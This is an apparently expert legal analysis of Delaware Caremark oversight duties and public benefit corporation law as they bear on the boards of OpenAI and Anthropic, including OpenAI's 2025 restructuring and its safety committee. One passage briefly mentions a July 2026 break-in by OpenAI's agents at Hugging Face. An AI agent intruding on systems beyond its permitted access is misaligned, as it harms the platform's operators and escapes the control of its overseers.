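# Caremark Oversight Duties at OpenAI and Anthropic

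## What Delaware law requires of directors who oversee dangerous risks

A Caremark claim is a lawsuit that a stockholder brings on a corporation's behalf, accusing its directors of failing, in bad faith, to oversee its most serious risks. Any damages go to the corporation. The name comes from a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most disputes over how Delaware corporations are run.

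OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what duties their directors owe. If the board of such a company failed to oversee safety, a regulator could fine the company and an injured person could sue it, but the directors themselves would usually pay nothing. Through a Caremark claim, the directors can be held personally liable. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose in addition to meeting the ordinary oversight duty. Stockholders generally need a 2 percent stake to enforce the balancing requirement.

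### Care, loyalty and bad faith

Delaware directors owe their corporation a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. The distinction matters mostly because Section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation statute lets a company's charter free directors from damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Nearly every large Delaware corporation has such a clause, which lawyers call an exculpation clause. Where one applies, a stockholder who can show only that the directors were careless about a danger cannot collect damages from them.

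Caremark International was a health care company whose employees had paid doctors to refer patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million. When Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the stockholders' suit, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about such trouble reaches them in time. He also called a claim that directors had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Strine (2019) repeated that line 23 years later in *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

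The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions, and the bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The court held that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, so directors cannot be exculpated for a bad-faith failure of oversight. It said directors can fail by setting up no system for reporting and control, or by having one and consciously ignoring it, most obviously by disregarding the red flags it produces. In either case, they are liable only if they know they are neglecting their duty. Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets the Duty to Act in Good Faith* presented that last requirement as a probable reading of an unclear passage, but later courts have treated it as settled.

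AmSouth's stockholders lost because the bank's directors had tried to oversee compliance, even though their system failed and the failure was expensive. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) recounts that the court relied largely on a report by the accounting firm KPMG. The board had approved policies, assigned staff to compliance and received periodic reports.

Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel who traced the doctrine in June 2026, notes that the Court of Chancery extended the oversight duty to officers in a 2023 case about McDonald's, with each officer responsible for his or her own area. At an AI company, the duty would cover the chief executive and probably whoever runs safety. Exculpation protects officers less than directors, because Delaware does not allow it for officers in suits on the corporation's behalf.

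### Blue Bell and Boeing

Courts almost always dismissed Caremark claims at the pleading stage until *Marchand*, a Delaware Supreme Court decision written by Leo Strine, then the chief justice. The case concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker that had a listeria outbreak in 2015 in which three people died. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its stockholders.

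The plaintiff obtained the board's minutes and based his case on what they omitted. Inspectors had been finding dripping condensation and other hazards in the plants since 2009. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, and managers knew about these problems. The minutes contain no discussion of listeria until February 2015, two days after the first recall, and the only earlier mention of sanitation was a manager's report that an outside audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject, and did not require managers to pass on safety reports.

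The directors answered that Blue Bell followed federal food rules, gave its workers safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine found this insufficient because managers and inspectors did those things, and managers at any company will say something about operations at any board meeting. If that were enough, he wrote, Caremark would be "a chimera". Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with essentially one product, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it at board level. He added that the court was judging whether they had tried to have a monitoring system, not how well it worked. Because the case was at the pleading stage, the court had to draw every fair inference in the plaintiff's favor, and it never found that the directors had in fact acted in bad faith. They settled in 2020 for $60 million.

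Two years after *Marchand*, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, a much larger and more sophisticated company. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the stockholders, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. The court let them proceed on two theories: that the board had no safety monitoring system before the first crash, and that it ignored a red flag afterwards. Federal regulation of aircraft did not shield the directors from these claims, just as food inspection had not shielded Blue Bell's. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case, as JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reported.

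Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm advising boards, thought the more important lesson for litigation was that directors should document their oversight in a form they can give to stockholders who ask. But if an AI company's board has a safety committee, scheduled reports and tidy minutes, it is hard to claim that the board had no oversight system, even if the committee is not very good. A plaintiff would then have to show that directors learned of a specific danger and knowingly did nothing, for instance after an event like the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

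### Breaking the law and taking a risk

*Citigroup* (2009) marks the main limit on directors' oversight liability. The bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and its stockholders argued that the directors had ignored plain signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. The plaintiffs did not deny that Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk, and their complaint was really that the directors had misjudged it. Delaware protects such misjudgments through the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis. Companies make money by taking risks, and it is hard for a judge who knows how a risk turned out to decide whether taking it was reasonable. Directors do not have similar freedom to let their company break the law.

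AI safety doesn't fall clearly on either side of this line. Suppose a board hears that a new model has a small and disputed chance of helping someone build a weapon, and approves its release anyway. A plaintiff would compare the decision to Boeing's neglect of airplane safety. The directors would call it a business judgment about an uncertain risk, and the plaintiff might well lose without evidence that the company broke a rule.

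The closest precedent is probably the 2022 suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which hackers had reached thousands of its customers. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a business but dismissed the case. In *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, Jeffrey Saviano and colleagues distinguish SolarWinds from the cases about "positive law", meaning binding statutes and regulations. The court suggested that directors might be liable for a risk outside positive law only in "an extreme hypothetical". Saviano and colleagues think AI could plausibly supply one. They may be right, but the SolarWinds plaintiffs lost even though they could point to a real and very damaging attack.

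Binding rules on AI safety therefore matter a good deal to a Caremark plaintiff. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from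 models they use internally. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

The duty to follow the published framework is probably the most useful part of SB 53 for a plaintiff. Before the statute, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run had broken a voluntary commitment. Now it may have broken the law, and a board that knows and does nothing looks more like Blue Bell's than Citigroup's. The statute's weakness is that each company writes its own framework, so directors who diligently monitor compliance with a lax one have a good defense.

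Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) warned boards that there is no baseline of compliance that would let directors feel safe about AI. The law firm was writing mainly for companies that use AI tools, and a large developer covered by SB 53 has somewhat more of a baseline. Meson argues that the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide, has become the working standard for everyone, though he concedes that there is not yet a body of court decisions citing it. Following the framework would help directors show good faith, but ignoring a voluntary guide is much weaker evidence of bad faith than ignoring a statute. Meson is more convincing when he says that the duty concerns process, so directors need not understand how a language model works but must make a good-faith effort to supervise the company's reliance on it.

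### How a derivative suit proceeds

The board normally decides whether a corporation sues, and directors seldom vote to sue themselves. Derivative suits exist so that a stockholder can bring the corporation's claim when the board will not.

Section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute limits who may bring a derivative suit. The plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the wrong or received it afterwards by operation of law, such as by inheritance. The courts also require the plaintiff to keep holding stock while the suit lasts. Someone who buys shares after reading about a safety scandal cannot bring a derivative suit over it. Customers and members of the public who own no stock cannot bring one either, even if the company's product has badly hurt them.

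Before suing, a careful plaintiff requests documents under Section 220, which lets stockholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, inspect the corporation's books and records. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed that right to a list of mostly formal documents, including board minutes, materials that the board received and directors' independence questionnaires. Emails and text messages are now much harder to get. The change should do less harm to plaintiffs who claim that the board had no oversight system, since in *Marchand* the lack of relevant discussion in the minutes was enough. It does more harm to plaintiffs who claim that individual directors knew about a red flag and chose to ignore it, because the directors may have discussed it only in private messages.

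The stockholder must next either ask the board to sue or show, with specific facts and before any discovery, that asking would be futile. Most cases fail at this step, known as demand futility. A stockholder who asks and is refused can rarely overcome the refusal. To assess futility, a court considers whether each director profited personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who profited or faces such liability. At least half the board must meet one of these conditions. In *Marchand*, the claims against Blue Bell's executives depended on one director. By the lower court's count, the plaintiff needed eight compromised directors and had seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the family that ran the company. The family had also led a campaign that raised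 more than $450,000 to name a college building after him.

A Caremark plaintiff usually relies on the directors' likelihood of liability, and so must show at the outset that the case against most of them is strong. If the suit survives, the board can still appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate and ask the court to end it. Otherwise the parties usually settle. Meta stockholders' $8 billion claim went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. Yehonatan Shiman, writing in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* series, describes the trial as perhaps the first ever of a Caremark claim involving a public company's director.

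A Caremark claim is for harm to the corporation. Blue Bell's stockholder sued over the company's losses, and the families of the people who died had to bring their own cases. An AI disaster that killed many people would support a Caremark claim only to the extent that it cost the company money through fines, damages or lost business. If a near miss cost the company nothing, there would be little to recover, even if the directors had acted just as badly.

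### The suit against Alphabet's directors

A suit against directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one example of such a claim at an AI company with no special structure. Phil Rosen, a stockholder, sued 13 of them in federal court in California on November 11, 2026, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 74-page complaint about pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices. Rosen says that the defendants let Google train its AI on this material while telling investors that its AI was responsible. He wants damages paid to Alphabet, the return of executive pay, and changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

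The oversight theory is that Alphabet's directors ignored red flags about AI (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). The flags are largely other lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) lists copyright cases against Google going back to July 2023 and a biometric privacy case that Google settled for $100 million. These cases show that the directors had reason to know of the accusations, but not that they knew the training was illegal. Any director who believed on counsel's advice that it was lawful can cite that belief in answer to the charge of bad faith. Rosen also goes further than a typical Caremark plaintiff by alleging that the defendants adopted an unlawful strategy on purpose. Robert Rhee, in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats knowing violation of the law as a separate form of bad faith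 from failed oversight. A plaintiff who alleges a knowing violation doesn't need to argue about monitoring systems but has to prove a deliberate choice.

Demand futility may be the harder problem. Alphabet's directors and officers together hold 54.3 percent of the votes, and most of those belong to Page and Brin. But Delaware courts do not assume that a director is beholden to a controlling stockholder just because that stockholder's votes elected the director. According to Bot Mutiny, Rosen's allegations about the defendants rest on information and belief from his lawyers' investigation. Unless that investigation included board records, he starts with less evidence than Blue Bell's stockholder had. Rijo reports that, as of November 29, Alphabet had not responded and no court had tested the claims.

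Rosen is one of several such suits. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* reports three derivative suits against executives at Microsoft and Adobe, and the *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026) contains nearly the same allegations about voice recordings. All of these suits concern legal exposure from training data or executives' statements to investors about AI, and none is about a dangerous model.

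An earlier suit against Alphabet's leaders ended with the company promising to spend $500 million on its own compliance and oversight. According to Alphabet's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*, stockholders accused directors and executives of exposing the company to antitrust enforcement, in part through poor oversight. Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation* records that a judge approved the $500 million settlement in September 2025 and awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $37 million. Before approving it, the judge pointed out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the $500 million was a total, not an additional sum, and asked the parties about the compliance spending Alphabet had already projected.

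## How public benefit corporation status changes the duty and the right to sue

Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors may look after the public only as a means of serving stockholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must also weigh the public's interests as an end in themselves. Delaware created the form in 2013 after lobbying by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies as good corporate citizens. Frederick Alexander chaired the bar committee that recommends changes to the state's corporation law. Alexander (2016), in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook*, recalls that the committee's first reaction was "far from positive" because its members thought regulation was a better way to protect society and feared giving managers too much discretion. The statute they drafted widened directors' duties but let only stockholders enforce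 them.

### The text of Sections 365 and 367

Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires the board, in managing the company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit that its charter names. The section does not rank these interests or assign them weights. At an AI developer, the people materially affected would presumably include anyone a dangerous model could hurt.

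People who have an interest in the public benefit, or who are affected by what the company does, have no right to enforce the duty. Under Section 365(b), a director owes them no duty merely because of that interest or effect.

Section 365(b) also contains the safe harbor, which covers any "decision implicating the balance requirement". A director who makes such a decision satisfies his or her fiduciary duties to the stockholders and the corporation if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only an irrational decision fails that last condition. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020) calls the safe harbor a statutory business judgment rule.

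Under Section 365(c), a director's failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause unless the director has a conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. A standard exculpation clause therefore protects a PBC's unconflicted directors from damages for bad balancing. The Delaware Code (2018) only allowed companies to write Section 365(c)'s protection into their charters. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) made it the default, so a company that wants its directors to face damages for bad balancing must now write that into its charter.

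Under section 367, plaintiffs may not bring "any action to enforce the balancing requirement" unless they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At a private company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock, but after a listing they would need only $2 million. They must also meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit. The older wording, in the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), permitted 2 percent holders to bring a derivative suit. The 2020 amendment barred everyone else from bringing any kind of suit to enforce the balancing requirement.

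### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

For more than a decade, courts rarely had to interpret these sections. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon, but finds that case law on their directors' duties is still scarce. Vice Chancellor Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery issued the main decision, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, on July 29, 2026, in a case unrelated to AI.

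MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was going to miss a deadline in its loan agreements, which required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025. Two funds, Tilden Park and King Street, held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in new financing, with an option to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. The company's 2021 financing round had valued a share at $15.50. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85 percent of the company.

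The board appointed a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for a way to raise the money with less dilution. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, which the chief executive and a company lawyer had also recommended. The committee approved the deal in March without holding the vote. Stockholders with nearly 30 percent of the stock then sued the committee's members for breach of fiduciary duty and the two funds for aiding the breach.

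The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon* (1986), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who sell control of a company must get stockholders the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this duty does not bind PBC directors, because a director who must put the highest price first cannot balance it against the other interests in Section 365(a). Under *Revlon*, courts also review a sale of control more strictly, asking whether the directors acted reasonably. Cook left open whether some version of that review, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, still applies. Alexander had predicted in 2016 that it would.

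Cook could leave the point open because the safe harbor ended the case. The plaintiffs had to plead facts suggesting that the committee fell outside it, and they had already conceded that its members were disinterested. Their complaint that the committee had searched the market poorly concerned only the stockholders' financial interests, and they alleged nothing about whether the committee had informed itself of the other interests it had to balance. They also could not call the deal irrational, since MPower had received cash that it badly needed. In a later brief they argued that the committee had done no balancing at all. Cook rejected this as late and unsupported, and noted that they could have requested the company's records before suing.

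The funds also avoided liability. An exculpation clause protects a director from damages but does not erase the breach, so others may still be liable for aiding it. A decision that falls within Section 365(b) is not a breach, so no one can be liable for aiding one. By the same reasoning, the safe harbor should defeat a request for an injunction as well as a claim for damages, though Cook did not need to address that point.

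Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, warn against reading too much into the ruling, because the plaintiffs had conceded a good deal and a higher court may disagree. Cook did not decide how strictly a court should test whether directors informed themselves before selling control. He also left open whether the conflict of interest in Section 365(c) must involve the directors who made the decision or could involve anyone on the board. He remarked in passing that a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by pleading that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, but added that Section 365(c) seems to block this route to damages when nobody has a conflict. The opinion does not discuss oversight claims or Section 367, which these plaintiffs easily satisfied.

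### Boards that were not watching

A lawsuit over safety against an AI company's directors might well concern something they never considered. The safe harbor protects informed decisions, so it does not cover a board that made no decision. If Blue Bell had been a PBC, its directors could hardly have claimed that their silence about listeria was an informed decision. The ordinary business judgment rule has the same limit. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court said that the rule does not apply where directors have abdicated their functions or, without a conscious decision, failed to act. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, read Section 365(b) as a statutory version of that rule, as do Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo. If they are right, the limit presumably applies to the safe harbor too.

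Directors would answer that a board is always deciding how closely to monitor the company. A board that approves a safety budget and asks for a report twice a year has divided the company's money and its own attention among competing interests, which is roughly what Section 365(a) requires. This argument is decent if the board has a thin monitoring system but poor if it has none. It also helps directors who discussed a warning and chose to carry on, because under *Aronson* a conscious decision not to act can be a valid business judgment.

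Section 365(b) does not expressly require good faith, so directors who knowingly let the company keep breaking the law could argue that it protects their decision if the decision was informed, disinterested and profitable. A court would probably reject this argument. Delaware charters corporations only for lawful business, and Leo Strine, in an article that the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted in *Drakes Landing*, described section 365(b)'s safe harbor as protection for "good faith balancing".

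Section 365(c) may be the greater danger to plaintiffs, because it covers any "failure" to balance and any resulting "act or omission", not just decisions. Directors could argue that ignoring a safety problem was a failure to balance and therefore cannot be bad faith. The plaintiff's best answer is that Section 365(c) only stops a failure to balance from amounting to bad faith on its own. Directors who knowingly neglect their duty to monitor act in bad faith at any Delaware corporation, whether or not they also balanced badly.

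No court has ruled on these points. The text suggests that the safe harbor does not protect a board with no system for monitoring safety, and that whether it protects a board that ignored a red flag depends on whether the directors made a decision.

### Whether Section 367 covers oversight claims

If a Caremark claim counts as a suit to enforce the balancing requirement, only plaintiffs who meet the ownership threshold may bring it. If it is an ordinary loyalty claim, a stockholder with one share may bring it, subject to the usual rules for derivative suits.

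The statutory text supports the view that a small stockholder can bring an oversight claim without meeting Section 367's ownership threshold. Section 367 covers suits over the balancing requirement of Section 365(a) and does not mention fiduciary duties generally, although the drafters named them in Section 365(b). Under Section 361, the rest of Delaware's corporation law still applies to a PBC except where the subchapter imposes additional or different requirements. Directors owed the duty of loyalty, the source of the oversight duty, long before PBCs existed. The official summary of HB 341 also ties the threshold to a balancing requirement "to which public benefit corporations are subject", which suggests a duty specific to PBCs.

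The directors could argue that Section 365(a) governs how a board manages the whole business, which includes overseeing safety. They could also argue that the legislature extended Section 367 in 2020 to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", so a plaintiff should not be able to avoid it by calling the claim something else. Balancing claims and Caremark claims can also look very similar. According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, a balancing plaintiff could allege that the board had stopped pursuing one of the required interests, or had pursued it so weakly as to show "conscious disregard". A complaint that an AI company's directors consciously disregarded the danger to the public fits that description, and it would also look like a Caremark claim.

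But if managing the business always means balancing, almost any fiduciary suit against a PBC's board would need to meet the threshold, even one against a director who enriched himself at the company's expense. Nothing in the summary of HB 341 suggests that the legislature wanted this. Before the amendment, Alexander expected the law on conflicted directors to apply to PBCs much as it does to other companies.

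*Splitting Caremark* (2026) suggests a more workable way to separate oversight claims from balancing claims. It argues that the oversight duty exists partly to make corporations obey public law, and that courts generally require a violation of law before holding directors liable for poor oversight. Balancing, by contrast, mostly concerns choices that the law leaves open. On that view, a stockholder brings an oversight claim by alleging that the board knowingly let the company break safety rules, at great cost to the company, and a balancing claim by alleging that the board cared too little about humanity. This distinction is an inference from the text and from the purpose of each duty, and no court has yet decided whether Section 367 covers oversight claims.

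### One ignored warning, pleaded twice

A hypothetical private AI developer is a PBC with a standard exculpation clause and no charter term changing Section 365(c). Its head of safety writes to the board that the company has skipped tests required by its published safety framework, and that its next model may help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen. The directors, who have no conflicts of interest, read the memo but never discuss it. The company releases the model on schedule. California fines the company for violating its framework, and large customers cancel their contracts. An engineer who has owned 0.01 percent of the stock throughout wants to sue.

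If she claims that the directors failed to balance interests properly because they put revenue ahead of the public, she cannot file until she finds other stockholders who together hold nearly 2 percent of the shares. If she finds them, the directors will invoke the safe harbor, and she will reply that it does not apply because they never made a decision. Had they met and voted to release the model, the memo would have hurt her case by helping to show that they were informed. Even if the safe harbor does not apply, Section 365(c) and the exculpation clause would rule out damages. She could ask for an injunction, but it could not prevent a release that has already happened.

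If she pleads bad-faith oversight, she would argue that the memo was a red flag that the company was breaking California law, and that the directors knowingly did nothing about it. She can probably sue with the shares she has. The safe harbor probably does not apply, because the directors made no decision. If they had voted to go ahead, she would argue that it does not cover knowing illegality. The exculpation clause would not protect the directors, so the company could recover its losses from them. But this claim is much harder to prove, because she must establish demand futility and plead specific facts suggesting that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

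Without the skipped tests, the memo would warn only of a disputed danger that no rule addresses. Her oversight complaint would then look more like the failed suits against the directors of Citigroup and SolarWinds, and the directors could more easily argue that it is really a balancing claim. A broken rule would thus make bad faith easier to plead and Section 367 easier to avoid, so her lawyers would be wise to focus the complaint on the rule and say very little about the company's mission.

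### Criticism of the form

In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025), Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, calls AI companies' use of PBCs "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". He says a goal like ensuring that advanced AI "benefits all of humanity" is vague enough to justify almost anything. PBCs need to report on their public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. The people AI is most likely to harm cannot sue. Marquis wants PBCs to commit to specific goals with deadlines and to publish detailed annual reports audited by independent experts.

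Marquis goes slightly too far when he writes that Delaware does not require measurable standards. Section 366 requires a report every two years that includes the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress and objective facts based on them. But the board picks its own standards, and no outsider has to check the results. The report might still help a plaintiff, since an AI developer whose report contained no safety objective would have trouble showing that its board had seriously considered the public.

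*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that legal scholars also doubt the form can hold directors to account when only stockholders may sue and courts defer heavily to the board. Some also consider the form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already gives directors of ordinary corporations a lot of room to consider people other than stockholders.

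The usual defense of the PBC form is that it frees directors to act on the public's behalf. Directors of an ordinary company who delay a profitable model must be able to say that the delay will eventually benefit stockholders. PBC directors can say that the model is dangerous and that they judged public safety worth the lost revenue. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo call this legal protection "an enormous advantage" for a business with public aims. After *Drakes Landing*, a PBC's board could probably also sell the company to a lower bidder with a better safety record. Alexander thought that a court might then require the directors to show they had taken reasonable steps to secure the promised benefit.

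Fried and Reiter, in a paper summarized by Governance Intelligence, worry that the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic could use this freedom to sacrifice investors' returns to goals such as AI safety. Public benefit corporation status does help a cautious board, as its defenders say, because the board can spend heavily on safety with little fear of investor lawsuits. It also gives much the same protection to a board that wants to spend almost nothing on safety, as long as that board considers the question and keeps the company within the law.

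## OpenAI: a nonprofit parent and directors who must put safety before profit

OpenAI's directors have less of this freedom because the company's charter forbids them to consider profit on safety and security issues. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on that rule in 2025 before they would let the company restructure.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it raised money through a limited liability company that the nonprofit's board managed. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above everything else. The directors therefore owed their first duty to the mission in every business decision, including those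 unrelated to safety. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed moving the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. After the two attorneys general intervened, it offered a plan that left the nonprofit in charge.

### The October 2025 restructuring

The business became OpenAI Group PBC on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 percent of the stock and Microsoft about 27 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell material assets. The Foundation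 could sell its entire 26 percent and still choose the board, as Aguilar and Bracy warn investors in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026).

Stockholders other than the OpenAI Foundation can remove directors but cannot pick their replacements. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that removal takes a two-thirds vote, and that these stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to vote for it.

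The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory body that included chief executive Sam Altman. It can now require safeguards on a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get.

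The agreement with California gave OpenAI a year to have one more director who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met that requirement about six weeks early, on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the SSC and made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

OpenAI Group also promised to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that the company had not yet published a report. The company appears not to have published one by early December either, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary.

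### A duty to consider only the mission

The charter clause requires OpenAI Group's directors "to consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule replaces the balancing that Section 365(a) requires of other PBC boards.

A stockholder who lost money because of a cautious safety decision might argue that a charter cannot cancel a statutory duty. The agreement describes the clause as consistent with Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, under which the board manages the company except as the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Courts have not tested whether that exception allows a charter to remove the balancing duty. A court would probably hesitate to strike down a clause that two attorneys general demanded and that investors could read before they bought.

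If the clause is valid, the safe harbor in Section 365(b) may not cover safety decisions. It protects decisions that implicate the balancing requirement, and directors who may consider only the mission have no competing interests to balance. The ordinary business judgment rule would still protect an informed, good-faith view of what the mission requires. But if the board's papers showed that it cut short a model's safety tests to meet a revenue target, the directors would have weighed an interest that the charter barred them from considering. If they did so knowingly, they acted in bad faith, and an exculpation clause would not protect them. Section 365(c) should not help them either, because it excuses a failure to balance rather than a breach of the charter.

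Section 367's 2 percent threshold should not apply, for a similar reason. The plaintiff would be enforcing the charter, not the balancing requirement. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that the mission is also the company's stated public benefit, so a claim that the board neglected it is still a balancing claim. The plaintiff has the better reading of the text, but no court has ruled on the question.

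The rule is hard to enforce because it restricts directors' reasons but permits almost any decision. A board can release a risky model if it honestly believes the release serves humanity. OpenAI's directors could say that revenue pays for safety research, or that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three favor financial interest when it conflicts with the public good. Even if she is right, that motive would be hard to prove because board minutes seldom record it.

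The charter also leaves "safety and security" undefined, as Aguilar and Bracy note. The phrase surely covers releasing a powerful model, but it might not cover lobbying against a safety bill. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly including such lobbying.

The rule may help plaintiffs more in an ordinary Caremark claim. OpenAI's directors can't easily defend lax monitoring as balancing competing interests, because how closely to monitor a dangerous model is itself a safety question.

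### Serving on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that serving on two boards does not dilute the loyalty a director owes each corporation.

The two roles should rarely conflict on safety, because both require the director to follow the mission. They can conflict when OpenAI Group raises money, sets prices or plans a stock market listing. The nine directors must balance stockholders' returns against other interests when they act for OpenAI Group. They must also judge, as directors of the Foundation, whether OpenAI Group is still serving the mission, and replace themselves on its board if it isn't. The agreement with California requires annual training on the two sets of duties,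 which OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside counsel provide together.

The Foundation has a financial stake in speed too. It will receive additional shares if OpenAI Group's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC toward releasing models. The coalition also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group "ensures safety". This is an odd description of the Foundation, which has the power to halt a release, but he was answering a question about safety research staff, so it doesn't prove that he has forgotten the Foundation's oversight role.

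### Who could sue

The Foundation is the best-placed plaintiff. It owns far more than 2 percent of OpenAI Group, so it could bring a balancing claim as well as a Caremark claim. It could also sue to enforce the SSC's contract, or remove directors without going to court. But nine of its directors would have to authorize a suit against themselves. They could leave the decision to Kolter and Christiano. Christiano joined too late to bear any blame for the events of July 2026, but Kolter might have to judge his own committee's work.

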